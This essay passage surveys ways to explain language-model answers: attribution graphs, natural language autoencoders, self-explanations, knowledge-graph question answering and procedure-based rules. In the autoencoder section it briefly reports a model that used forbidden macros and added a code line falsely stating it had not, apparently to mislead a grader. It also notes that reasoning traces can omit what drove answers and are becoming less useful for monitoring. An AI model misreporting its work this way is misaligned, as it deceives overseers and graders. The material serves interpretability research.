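4. They estimate how far each feature pushes later features and the final token up or down. For example, if a "Jørn Utzon" feature has strength 4 and each unit adds 0.5 to the score for "Copenhagen", the link between them has a weight of 2.
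5. They discard the weak links and test the others by changing a feature and running the model again.

The result is a diagram called an attribution graph. For the opera house question, it might show "Sydney Opera House" activating "Jørn Utzon", which activates "Copenhagen". A direct link from the building to the city would suggest a memorised shortcut, and a path through "Danish architect" would suggest a guess. LIME could highlight the same two words in all three cases.

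Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph to investigate the 491 case. A feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model was still processing the problem, so the model had computed the answer before it called the tool. Both its own result and the tool's 492 influenced its reply, but its own result had more influence, which is the kind of fact the user needed.

Such an explanation is also hard to produce. Each graph covers one prediction, so a reply of 200 tokens would need about 200 graphs. Features leave gaps in coverage, and somebody has to interpret the labels. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had scaled back from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, according to Smith in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic, whose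 team had long aimed to fully understand how neural networks work.

Cammarata is more optimistic about the original goal. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters, without training a second network to untangle them. Cammarata attributes the neurons that seemed too mixed to interpret largely to ordinary design faults in early image models. After later design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of one such model became easy to interpret. Even if the hypothesis is right, understanding individual neurons falls far short of explaining an answer, which involves a great many of them.

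A more basic problem with all these methods is that they can find explanations where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to social emotions. Similarly, word-scoring methods, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test every explanation against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is, but few users could do that for themselves.

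### Turning internal activity into text

Several newer tools produce words instead of diagrams. The simplest are "lenses", which convert an activation from a middle layer into a list of likely words. For the opera house question, a good lens might show "Utzon" halfway through the network, even if the model never writes the name. The Jacobian lens does this using the average effect of small changes at that layer on the rest of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version that sorts activations into clusters and mostly discards the noisy ones. In preliminary tests, it more reliably showed the intermediate ideas a model used in its reasoning.

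An Activation Oracle, a modified copy of the model, can give a fuller answer. It takes an activation and a question about it, such as "Is this about a person?", and writes a reply. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that it is trained on questions with known answers, such as questions about hidden instructions or the preceding words. Whether it can also describe reasoning that nobody has labelled depends on how well that training generalizes.

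Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, need no such labels. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short text z. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error of this round trip:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

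The researchers score the activations rebuilt by the reconstructor (AR) on a scale where 0 means no better than the average of all activations and 1 means perfect. They first train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text, which gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its original writing style. Without it, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the verbaliser could drift into descriptions that the reconstructor can use but people can't understand.

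In the 491 case, these texts gave the first sign that the model had worked out its answer in advance. They also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model wrote its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. In another case, a model told not to use macros used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The texts described this line as a way to mislead a grader, a purpose the model's own output never mentioned.

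One experiment tested whether such a text describes something that affects the output. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the text for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit and related words in the text to fit a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model replaced "rabbit" about half the time, most often with "mouse" or "house". This suggests that the text partly captured something the model was using.

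The texts also contain falsehoods. For the couplet, one text quoted a line about "my white jacket" that was not in the prompt. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true. But these findings come from claims about the prompt, which anyone can check by reading it, and a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch.

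A low reconstruction error doesn't rule out such falsehoods. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that a low error shows only that the text contains enough information to rebuild the activation. In an artificial setting where the researchers knew the truth, the two copies consistently developed private codes, in which false wording carried the information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this in their own autoencoders, since paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French barely affected the score. This is evidence against hidden codes, but the details in the texts could still be false.

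Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, avoids part of the problem by training a model to produce example texts that strongly activate a given direction. Anyone with access to the original model can run an example through it and check whether it strongly activates the direction. However, the reader has to work out what the examples have in common.

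Lindsey reported in a December 2026 update that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into text is turning out to be tractable. Anthropic already builds monitors for its production models on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the primary safeguard. An end user who sees one translated sentence and cannot check it should be at least as cautious as the team that built the tools.

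### Letting the model explain itself

Asking the model for an explanation takes far fewer resources, and it is the only option for most users of commercial chatbots. What a self-explanation can reveal depends on the information available to the model when it writes the explanation.

A model writes its reasoning trace before its answer and predicts the answer partly from the trace, so the trace can show intermediate results that the model used. If it contains "The architect was Henning Larsen", a user who knows that someone else was the architect can see where the answer went wrong. The trace can't show how the model arrived at the name, because that computation happened in the model's layers between one token and the next. The model may also have computed its answer before it wrote the trace, and experiments have found traces that leave out what actually influenced the answer.

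This limit may be getting worse, because a model that needs to write out less of its reasoning can leave more of it out. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the traces of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Companies instead show summaries that a second model writes from the trace. A summary can't reveal more than the trace contains, and it can easily reveal less. Suppose the trace reads, "I'm not sure where Utzon was born. He was Danish, so Copenhagen is likely." A summary might read, "Identified the architect and his birthplace." Most people would accept that summary as fair, even though it omits what the user needed to know, that the model guessed the birthplace.

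A justification written after the answer cannot have influenced it. To write one, the model reads the question, its own answer and the user's "Why?", and predicts a suitable reply. If a developer changed the model's answer from "Copenhagen" to "Aalborg" in the record of the conversation, the model could just as easily justify an answer it never gave.

Such a justification may still be faithful. The model's activations for the earlier part of the conversation are available to it as it writes, much as the early result of 491 was available when Claude wrote its reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite earlier work in which models could sometimes report an idea that researchers had inserted into their activations. So a model may have some access to what it did. But a user can't tell a report based on that access from a plausible reconstruction, because both are written equally fluently.

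### One model's reasoning, another model's answer

If a trace contains the grounds for an answer, other models that read it should reach the same answer. Pal, Bau and Singh tested this in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (January 2026), using five open models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. The main test used 100 questions in which a model had to work out a clinical value from a patient's notes. They used a separate model to remove any statement of the final answer from one model's trace, then put that trace where another model's own trace would normally go.

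Shared reasoning raised the models' rate of agreement from 25% to 66%. On a second set of tasks, in which the models had to state the rule behind a few examples, agreement rose from 54% to 62%. The best results came from reasoning traces that several models wrote together, with another model choosing the least surprising sentence at each step.

The models also agreed more often on wrong answers. Without a trace, gpt-oss-20b got 45% of the clinical questions right, but it got 26% when given the trace of OpenThinker-7B, a weaker model. After the researchers gave a small DeepSeek model extra training on the clinical questions, its traces raised agreement among the other models from 11% to 39% but did not raise the share of correct answers (30% before, 29% after).

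These results show that other models can follow the content of traces, which counts against the idea that traces are decoration or a private code. They don't show that the original model depended on that content, because a well-argued justification written after the answer might also lead other models to the same answer.

Pal and colleagues also asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate traces for clarity. The researchers gave higher ratings to traces that made models agree, and agreement predicted the ratings better than accuracy did. The study compared only four ways of producing traces, and participants rated the traces without using them for a task, so it provides little evidence about whether reading traces helps people catch mistakes. Still, the result is slightly worrying because it suggests that people may prefer reasoning that leads models to the same answer over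 reasoning that is correct.

### LLMCheckup, a dialogue about the model

*LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) combines both approaches in one chat window. Users can ask about a model's answer in ordinary language and then ask follow-up questions, which fits Miller's finding that explaining is part of a conversation.

The model under examination carries out most of the steps itself. It turns the user's question into a short command, such as one that selects item 26 and requests a rationale. Software then runs the command and puts the result into a ready-made sentence. The operations include scoring the words of the input (with LIME, among other methods), finding similar examples, rewording the input, changing it so that the answer changes, and writing a justification. The tool also suggests related operations, offers tutorials for beginners, and can link to a web search.

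So a user who asks "Why Copenhagen?" might get word scores, which come from calculations on the model, or a rationale, which the model writes. These are very different kinds of evidence, but both appear as chat replies from the same assistant, so a user who doesn't know the difference could easily give them equal weight. The changed questions are easier to judge because the user can test them. If the tool reports that replacing "architect" with "first conductor" would change the answer, the user can ask the new question and see whether it does.

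Wang and colleagues found that the best model chose the right command for 88% of 119 test questions, up from 67% with an older technique. On the other 14 questions, a user would get an answer to something they hadn't asked. Current models would probably do better, since these date from 2023. The researchers left user studies for future work, so the paper offers no evidence that the dialogue helps anyone. The word scores also require access to the model's weights, so users can't get them for the leading commercial chatbots unless the owners build the tool in.

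### Translation for lay users

An objection to this view is that highlighted words and circuits mean little to most people. Ehsan and Riedl raise it about neurons, and Sheth and colleagues about saliency maps. Even Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the outputs of the company's older tools were complex objects that trained researchers had to interpret with care.

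Defenders can reply that this is a problem of presentation, and that somebody can translate the explanations. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a system that would let experts in any field question a model, get explanations in terms of their own expertise and order corrections, without knowing how AI works. Parts of such a system already exist. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a model that receives only the direction of an internal feature and writes a plain description of it, even when the feature is new to the model. Sun's thesis includes two methods for writing explanations that are meant to be both faithful and easy to read.

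I think the reply answers the strongest version of the objection. A doctor who can't use an attribution graph could still use the sentence "The recommendation depended on the patient's age, not on the test result."

The more informative a translation is, though, the more likely it is to go beyond the measurement. For the opera house scores, a fixed template might produce "The words 'Sydney' and 'architect' mattered most," which is accurate but not very useful. A language model might write, "The model used these words to identify Jørn Utzon and then recalled his birthplace." This is what the user wanted to know, but the scores don't support it, because they could have been the same if the model had guessed. Translation also adds a second black box, since the translator is usually a language model whose own output needs explaining.

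Reading internal activity also takes a lot of computation. Anthropic notes that its autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a long conversation. Only the company that holds the weights can run such a tool on a closed model, so users would depend on that company for the translation and for any check on it.

Translating the model's process into a short label, such as "this looks like a guess", might serve end users better. A developer could test the label on questions where the process is known and publish how often it is wrong. The hypothetical tool that missed 5 of 20 guesses would be useful to users who knew that figure, but others might take a missing label as proof that the answer wasn't a guess.

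## The view that answers should be tied to facts in a knowledge graph

A user who learns that an answer was probably a guess still has to find out whether it is right. Supporters of knowledge graphs want a system to answer from a store of facts and display the facts it used, so that the user can check them. The opera house question needs two triples, (Sydney Opera House, architect, Jørn Utzon) and (Jørn Utzon, place of birth, Copenhagen), which together form the answer path.

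Almost anyone can read two facts and look up the one they doubt, whereas no user can follow the arithmetic of a network with billions of parameters. Users can also trace an error to a particular fact. Someone who already knows that Utzon designed the building only has to check where he was born. If the graph has separate relations for where people were born and where they grew up, a user who asks "Why not Aalborg?" can get a direct reply. Corrections are simple too, because when an editor changes the architect in the graph, every later answer that uses that triple also changes. An edit to a model's weights may not change every relevant answer.

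The best argument for this view is that it can make explanations faithful. When a database finds the answer by following the two triples, the path is a faithful explanation because following it is how the system got the answer. Nobody has to interpret activations or trust the model's account of itself. How far this holds depends on how much of the process is left to a language model.

The proposal suits only questions with factual answers. A set of triples cannot settle whether Utzon was right to resign or produce a friendly summary of his career.

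### Concepts attached to a network's output

The idea predates today's chatbots. In *Semantics of the Black-Box*, Gaur, Faldu and Sheth (2020) proposed explaining neural networks by linking what they had learned to concepts in a knowledge graph. One of their examples is a person who writes that others insist they have depression "even though manic episodes aren't characteristic to depression". When asked whether the writer suffers from depression, a language model answers yes, but the correct answer is no. They argue that such a mistake is very hard to investigate without background knowledge.

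Gaur and colleagues call their remedy knowledge infusion. In its shallow form, developers add concepts from a graph to the network's input. In its deep form, they connect the graph to the network's layers. Software compares the numbers in a layer with numerical versions of the graph's concepts, and prints the concepts that the layer seems to have learned. The graph's relations can then lead to a cause. For example, if a student gets a question on projectile motion wrong, a graph of school topics, combined with the student's record, can trace the weakness to quadratic equations, a topic from the previous grade. This gives the teacher something to act on, which a predicted exam score would not.

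Gaur and colleagues illustrate the idea but do not test it with teachers or clinicians. The idea also relies on matching a layer's numbers to a named concept, and these matches are open to the same doubts as the labels on features in circuit tracing.

*XplainLLM* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to language models that answer multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Its method has four steps.

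1. Software finds the part of ConceptNet, a graph of common-sense concepts, that relates to the question and its options. It uses the language model to score how relevant each concept is.
2. An added network, called a graph attention network, passes information between neighbouring concepts and learns how much weight to give each link.
3. The system predicts the answer from the language model's internal numbers combined with those of the added network, and ranks the concepts by weight.
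4. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 turns the top concepts into a paragraph on why the model chose its answer and another on why it rejected the alternatives.

The resulting dataset has 24,204 explanations of answers from two models, Llama-3-8B and RoBERTa-large. The "why not" paragraphs are a serious attempt to provide the contrast that Miller found people want. Fifty lay users rated a sample of 20 explanations on a scale from 0 to 1. Their average rating for understandability was 0.91 when the model's answer was right and 0.74 when it was wrong. For accuracy, the averages were 0.87 and 0.64. This gap is encouraging because explanations of wrong answers should look worse, but the participants did not have to decide whether to accept an answer.

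These paragraphs also reflect the language model's own process only indirectly, because an added network produces the weights and another model writes the prose. The ranked items are concepts, such as "river", which can be relevant or irrelevant but not false. A triple is more useful to a reader trying to catch mistakes, because the reader can look it up and may find that it is false.

### The opera house question as a graph query

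Later systems take their answers from the graph instead of using it to annotate answers from elsewhere. *RouterKGQA* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent one. With a small made-up graph, a similar procedure would handle the opera house question roughly as follows.

1. The system finds the entry in the graph that "the Sydney Opera House" refers to, a step called entity linking. The graph may have one entry for the building and another for the trust that runs it, and this question is about the building.
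2. It finds the relations it needs. The building's entry has relations such as location, opening date, architect and structural engineer. The question calls for "architect", followed by "place of birth".
3. It follows these relations from the building and collects the two triples, one that leads to Jørn Utzon and one that leads from him to Copenhagen.
4. It writes the same steps as a query, which is a precise request that a database can run.
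5. The database runs the query and returns "Copenhagen".
6. The user sees the answer together with the path: Sydney Opera House → architect → Jørn Utzon → place of birth → Copenhagen.

In SPARQL, a common query language for graphs, the query would look like this, with the names simplified:

```
SELECT ?architect ?city
WHERE {
  Sydney_Opera_House  architect       ?architect .
  ?architect          place_of_birth  ?city .
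}
```

The words with question marks are blanks. The database looks for triples that fit the first line of the pattern and fills in Jørn Utzon. It then looks for triples that fit the second line with Utzon as the subject, and fills in Copenhagen. Running the query again gives the same answer unless somebody changes the graph. Entity linking and the choice of relations, however, require interpreting the user's words, and a language model usually does this.

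If somebody had entered Aalborg as Utzon's place of birth, the query would still run normally, and the user would see a path ending in "Aalborg" that looks exactly as sound as the correct one. But the path contains a single, specific claim that the user can look up in under a minute. A chatbot's paragraph about Utzon's life could contain the same error among a dozen other claims, with nothing to show which of them the answer depended on.

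A mistake in the choice of relation is harder to catch by checking the facts. If the system had picked "structural engineer", the path would be Sydney Opera House → structural engineer → Ove Arup → place of birth → Newcastle upon Tyne. Both facts are true, so a user who checked them would find nothing wrong. The only sign of the error is that the path has "structural engineer" where the question had "architect".

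### Retrieving paths and then answering

Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, have a language model plan its route before it sees any facts. The model writes up to three plans, each of which is just a sequence of relations, such as "architect, then place of birth". Software follows each plan from the entity in the question and retrieves every path that fits. The model then reads these paths and writes an answer with an explanation. Because a plan contains no names, it still works after the facts in the graph change. The whole procedure is

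$$P(a \mid q, G) = \sum_{z} P(a \mid q, z, G)\,P(z \mid q)$$

where q is the question, G the graph, z a plan and a an answer. P(z | q) is the probability that the model writes plan z, and P(a | q, z, G) is the probability that it gives answer a after reading the paths retrieved with that plan. Both are probabilities because a language model does both jobs. Only the retrieval in between is exact.

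Luo and colleagues trained the planner on the shortest paths in the graph from the entities in a question to its known answer. This takes little effort, but a short path doesn't always match what the question asks. If the question is where an architect was born, and he died in the same city, "place of death" leads to the right answer in as few steps as "place of birth".

They tested the system on Freebase, a graph of about 126 million triples, with two sets of questions. On the harder set, Complex WebQuestions, ChatGPT's first answer was right 40% of the time without the graph and 53% of the time when it could read the retrieved paths. Another test removed the final step, in which the model chooses among the paths, and returned the end of every path as an answer. Only 19% of those answers were right, compared with 58% when the model chose. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on the model's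 choice among paths, and the path the user sees doesn't explain why the model chose it.

The problem appears in one of Luo and colleagues' examples, a question about where the home stadium is of the team that won the 1946 World Series. The system retrieved two paths, both running through the St. Louis Cardinals and the same "arena stadium" relation. One ends at Busch Stadium and the other at Roger Dean Stadium, the team's spring training ground in Florida. The model picked Busch Stadium, which is correct according to the benchmark, but nothing in the two paths favours one stadium over the other. ChatGPT, without the graph, answered Sportsman's Park. Luo and colleagues present this as a hallucination, although the Cardinals did play there in 1946. The answer is wrong only if the question is about the team's current stadium, and the triples have no dates that could settle that.

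### Letting the model explore the graph

In Think-on-Graph, also from 2023, the model searches outwards from the entity in rounds instead of planning in advance. It keeps a few promising relations and entities each round. Starting from the opera house, it would retrieve the building's relations, keep "architect" and perhaps "structural engineer", and follow them to Utzon and Arup. It would then check whether it had enough to answer, find that it had no birthplace yet, and start another round.

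This flexibility requires more calls to the language model. Yuan and colleagues measured an average of 10.9 per question, against two for Reasoning on Graphs. The answer also may not come from the graph. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can fall back on knowledge stored in its parameters when the search reaches its maximum depth. A user might then see an answer that the model recalled, next to a record of a search that didn't find it.

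Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore-on-Graph*, train a model to explore better. They give it the question and the relevant part of the graph, and it writes out a long line of reasoning before its answer. The model first learns to imitate reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. It then practises by reinforcement learning, in which it tries several lines of reasoning on each question and training strengthens the ones that score best. At first the score depends only on the answer. Later it also depends on the path:

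$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha R_{\text{path}}$$

R_outcome measures how well the model's answers match the correct ones. R_path is the share of triples on a known correct path that appear in the model's reasoning, and α sets how much R_path counts. If the reasoning on the opera house question named Sydney Opera House, architect and Jørn Utzon but never mentioned a place of birth, R_path would be 1/2.

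This is meant to find routes through the graph that a model would miss if it only imitated familiar ones, such as a route from Google through its subsidiary YouTube to an employee who lives in London. It works well on benchmarks. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 86.6% on Complex WebQuestions, compared with 74.1% for GPT-5 given the same inputs. But whether a YouTube employee counts as a Google employee depends on what the user meant, and longer routes require more such judgments.

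The path reward encourages the model to name the right triples but doesn't guarantee that any particular answer will be right. Software awards it by looking for the three parts of each triple anywhere in the text, so the sentence "Copenhagen is not the place of birth of Jørn Utzon" would earn the full reward. After training, the model's reasoning on Complex WebQuestions covered 72% of the triples on the known correct paths, up from 62% with imitation alone. Some of the missing triples belong to questions it got wrong, and some questions have more than one good path. Still, users who read this reasoning as an explanation should expect steps to be missing.

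### Allowing only paths that exist

*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) intervenes in token-by-token generation so that the model cannot write a path that is not in the graph.

1. Software collects every path up to a set length that starts from the entity in the question.
2. It writes each path as a sequence of tokens and stores them all in a prefix tree, a structure in which paths with the same beginning share a branch.
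3. While the model writes its path, software checks each possible next token against the tree and blocks any token that doesn't continue a stored path.
4. When the path is complete, the software lifts the restriction and the model writes a provisional answer.
5. A larger general model reads several of these paths and provisional answers and writes the final answer.

For a path w with tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, the restricted probability is

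$$P(w \mid q) = \prod_{i} P(w_i \mid q, w_{<i})\; C(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

where C is 1 if the tokens so far begin at least one path in the tree, and 0 if they don't. Suppose the model has written "Sydney Opera House → architect →" and gives a probability of 0.3 to "Jørn" and 0.6 to "Eero", for Eero Saarinen, who sat on the jury that chose Utzon's design (the numbers are invented). The tree contains no path that continues with "Eero", so C is 0 for that token and the model has to write "Jørn". One step earlier, however, the tree would have allowed "structural engineer" as readily as "architect".

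Luo and colleagues describe the result as "zero reasoning hallucination", meaning that every path the model writes is in the graph. Few methods in this field offer such a guarantee, but it covers only the path. The provisional and final answers both come from ordinary generation, so either may differ from the entity where the path ends.

Liu and colleagues describe a test of this method without the restriction. The paths that accompanied correct answers matched the graph far less often, but the share of correct answers on Complex WebQuestions hardly changed. The models could evidently reach most of those answers without a valid path, so a valid path next to a correct answer is weak evidence that the path produced the answer.

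### Queries that users can correct

A system relies most on the database when the language model only writes the query. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad, 2026) describes such a system for people who can't read query languages. A language model receives the question and a list of the graph's entry and relation types, and writes a query in Cypher, a language similar in purpose to SPARQL. The database runs the query, and the model then explains it step by step in plain words and comments on whether it seems sensible. If the user objects, the model edits the query instead of starting again.

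In one example, a user asks who wrote "graphclust". The query searches for a publication of that name and finds nothing. The explanation shows that the query searched for a publication, so the user can reply that graphclust is a software package. The model changes that one word in the query, and the database returns the author, Tabea Rebafka. The original query had passed the model's own plausibility check. The user could catch the mistake only because the explanation included the type of item the query was searching for.

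This design comes closest to an explanation that is faithful by construction, because the query is the procedure that produced the answer. But users read a summary of the query, which a language model writes. Pusch and colleagues tested this step with five models and 90 queries about films. The share of one-sentence summaries that were correct and complete ranged from 52% to 77%. In several models, the most common error was leaving out a year. For example, the summary of a query for films released after 2000 might mention only actors and their films, and a user would then mistake a partial list for a complete one.

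The researchers had planted errors in 75 of the queries, such as a relation that ran in the wrong direction. The models flagged between 68% and 89% of them. They also raised false alarms on between 0% and 47% of the 15 queries without errors. Only Pusch judged the summaries. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

The system also has to write the right query. Researchers tested 14 models on this task using two real graphs. On nine questions about mathematical software, which the researchers wrote themselves, most models got at least seven right with up to two corrections. Five questions from biologists who study spotted hyenas in Tanzania were much harder. Two models answered all five, and six answered none. GPT-5.2 answered four, but only one without a correction.

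One of the biologists' questions was what proportion of cubs had philopatric fathers, meaning males that stay in the clan they were born into. A model wrote a query that compared each father's birth clan with his current clan. This was a reasonable reading and would have returned a number, but it would also have counted any male that had left, fathered the cub elsewhere and come back. Pusch and colleagues corrected the model by asking it to check that the father had never changed clan. Only one of the 14 models got this question right at the first attempt. The researchers wrote the corrections themselves, using detailed notes on what the biologists meant, so the test doesn't show whether biologists would have noticed the problem. Biologists know far more about hyenas than the model does, but they would have had to spot the flaw in an explanation of a query that seemed to work.

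### Real paths that answer a different question

With all these designs, a computer can check that a path exists or that a query returned a certain result, but not that the path answers the question, because that depends on what the user meant. Yuan and colleagues, whose system treats any path that leads somewhere as good, acknowledge that "a reachable path may still be semantically incorrect".

A path often leads to several things, only some of which the user asked for. If someone asks which Harvard graduate became US president after 2000, for example, the path from the country to its presidents leads to all of them. RouterKGQA therefore adds constraints to the query, here that the person studied at Harvard and took office in 2000 or later. When the researchers removed all such constraints, the system still included a correct answer for 88% of the questions in Complex WebQuestions, the same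 as before. But it returned extra answers, each with a real path, so its F1 score, which also penalises wrong answers, fell from 82 to 47.

Yuan and colleagues also ran several earlier systems on the same version of Freebase, including ChatKBQA, which, like RouterKGQA, writes queries. The scores are for Complex WebQuestions, with a question counted as correct if any returned answer is right. The costs are for an easier set of questions.

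| System | What is certain about an answer | Score | Cost per 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | The steps explored are in the graph | 60.7% | $19.35 |
| Reasoning on Graphs | The retrieved paths are in the graph | 61.7% | $0.45 |
| Graph-constrained reasoning | The written path is in the graph | 74.6% | $0.89 |
| ChatKBQA | The query returned the answer | 85.2% | $0.46 |
| RouterKGQA | The query returned the answer | 89.7% | $0.57 |

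The systems that leave the most to the database did best and are also the easiest to audit, but this combination may not carry over to other graphs. RouterKGQA learned to write its paths from queries that came with the same benchmarks, and its score fell to 70.7% without the model trained on those queries. An organisation using its own graph would probably get results closer to those on the hyena questions, for which nobody had trained a model.

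A user can do the check that the software can't, by comparing the relations on the path with the words of the question. This is easy when the relation is called "architect", but harder with names from real graphs, such as Freebase's "location.administrative_division.first_level_division_of". It is harder still when the difference in meaning is small, as between a hyena that stayed and one that came back.

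### A graph for factory staff

Bayer, Lohr and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability*, applied the approach to manufacturing. In their test case, a robot arm places screws into holes at different angles, and several small machine learning models predict whether a placement will succeed. The graph records the tasks, the models, their training data, the hardware and the results of explanation methods such as SHAP. Workers and developers are meant to ask questions in ordinary language, and GPT-4o answers from the graph.

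GPT-4o first receives a list of the kinds of entries in the graph and picks the relevant ones. For a question about which tasks a certain dataset influences, it picks "dataset". It then picks the entry for that particular dataset, and software returns the graph's information about it. The model can keep retrieving connected entries until it signals that it has enough or until nothing new turns up. Finally, it writes the answer. In this example, it answered that the dataset influences one task, placing screws.

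Bayer and colleagues chose not to have the model write queries, which they regard as a further source of error. Pusch and colleagues want a query because it lets people inspect how the answer was derived from the data. Both have a point, but the case for queries seems stronger for end users. They can at least read a faulty query, whereas a model that misreads the facts it has retrieved leaves no record of the error.

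Twenty AI professionals rated the system's answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, understandability, structure and length. They rated eight answers as a developer would and eight as a worker would. Average ratings were in the middle to upper part of the scale, and were slightly higher and more uniform for the developer role. In the worker role, participants found some technical terms confusing and liked the length of the answers less as the questions became more complex. They wanted a short summary at the top. No factory workers took part, so the worker ratings reflect what AI professionals imagine workers would want. The researchers had confirmed beforehand that every answer was correct, so the study could not show whether anyone would notice a wrong one.

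A separate set of 24 difficult questions is more informative about errors. The system usually corrected false premises by pointing to facts in the graph, and it declined clearly off-topic questions. It was less reliable about its own limits and gave guidance for actions it couldn't carry out. It also tended to guess the meaning of ambiguous questions instead of asking for clarification.

One of these questions was "What task is easier?" The system answered that picking up screws is easier than placing them, partly because the graph listed four models for placing screws and none for picking them up. It reasoned that picking them up might be simple enough to need no model. A worker could confirm that the graph lists no models for that task, but this could equally mean that nobody had built one yet.

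## The view that answers should follow a written procedure

The factory knowledge graph that Bayer and colleagues used contained facts about screws and models but no method for deciding which of two tasks is easier, so GPT-4o made one up. Experts in many fields have already written their methods down, as in clinical guidelines, insurance claims policies and shop refund rules. Some researchers therefore want language models to follow such procedures and explain each answer by listing the steps and what the system found at each one.

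The proposal suits decisions where experts have agreed on the criteria in advance, such as whether a patient needs a specialist. It doesn't help with the opera house question, because nobody has written a procedure for finding out where Jørn Utzon was born.

### What a procedure adds to facts

Sheth, Gaur and colleagues (2022), in *Process Knowledge-Infused AI*, argue that systems need both facts and process knowledge, the ordered steps that experts follow. They describe a knowledge graph as "structured but not ordered". A graph can link depression to poor sleep, tiredness and loss of appetite, but these links don't specify which symptom to ask about next, how many symptoms matter or what to do about them. Clinical guidelines do specify these things, and clinicians already use them to reach and justify decisions, so a system that follows the same steps can explain its answer in clinicians'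 terms.

Sheth and colleagues' main example is the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. Patients rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks from 0 to 3, and the total, out of 27, indicates how severe the depression is. If a patient writes, "I've barely slept for three weeks", a chatbot that followed the questionnaire would ask about the other eight symptoms, and a clinician could read the result as easily as a paper form. They also had mental health professionals put follow-up questions about anxiety in order. The chatbot should ask whether a symptom is present, then how often it occurs, what may be causing it and what the person has tried. They warn that a model without such an order repeats the kinds of questions it has seen online, which may be unsafe for someone in distress.

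Another of the paper's examples is food advice for people with diabetes. A recommender that only compares a recipe's carbohydrates with the patient's daily limit could approve a dish whose carbohydrates come from added sugar. Dietary guidelines distinguish these from the carbohydrates in vegetables and fruit, so a system that followed the guidelines would check the source as well as the amount. It would also check the cooking method. According to the paper, the ingredients of potato fries are all acceptable for someone with diabetes, but deep-frying them produces trans fats, which are not.

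Order matters less in these examples than the argument implies. The PHQ-9 gives the same total whichever question comes first, and a graph could easily store the fact that deep-frying produces trans fats. The procedures mainly add a rule for the decision, such as the score at which a clinic should refer a patient. Such a rule shows a user why the result wasn't different, as the chest-pain score does at the urgent-care clinic. If a clinic refers everyone who scores 10 or more, a patient who scores 7 can see that they were three points short of a referral.

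### Turning a rule into a calculation

*Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Clinician-friendly Explanations* (Roy, Zi and colleagues, 2023) turns the idea into an algorithm called PK-iL. It splits a written rule into conditions and uses a language model only to judge whether a text meets each one. The rule then determines the answer from these judgments.

The simplest rule has one condition, C. If C is true, the label is 1, and otherwise it is 0. To judge C, the software converts both the text x and the wording of the condition into embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents meaning, and calculates their similarity S. One common measure, cosine similarity, runs from −1 to 1, and texts on the same subject usually score high. The condition counts as true if the similarity reaches a threshold θ:

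$$c(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S(e_x, e_C) \ge \theta_C \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Many rules have several conditions that must all hold. Because each c is either 0 or 1, their product is 1 only if every condition is true. For a label l, the rule is therefore

$$r_l(x) = \prod_{j} c_j(x)$$

where j runs over the conditions for that label.

The paper illustrates this with three labels. A text gets label 1 if conditions 1 and 2 hold, label 2 if conditions 1 and 3 hold, and label 3 otherwise. A shop could use this rule to sort complaints, with label 1 for its safety team, label 2 for refunds and label 3 for the general queue. A customer writes, "The kettle I bought last week has stopped heating, and I'd like my money back." With invented similarities and thresholds, the software might find this:

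| Condition | Similarity | Threshold | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The product is faulty | 0.72 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 2. The product is dangerous | 0.48 | 0.55 | No |
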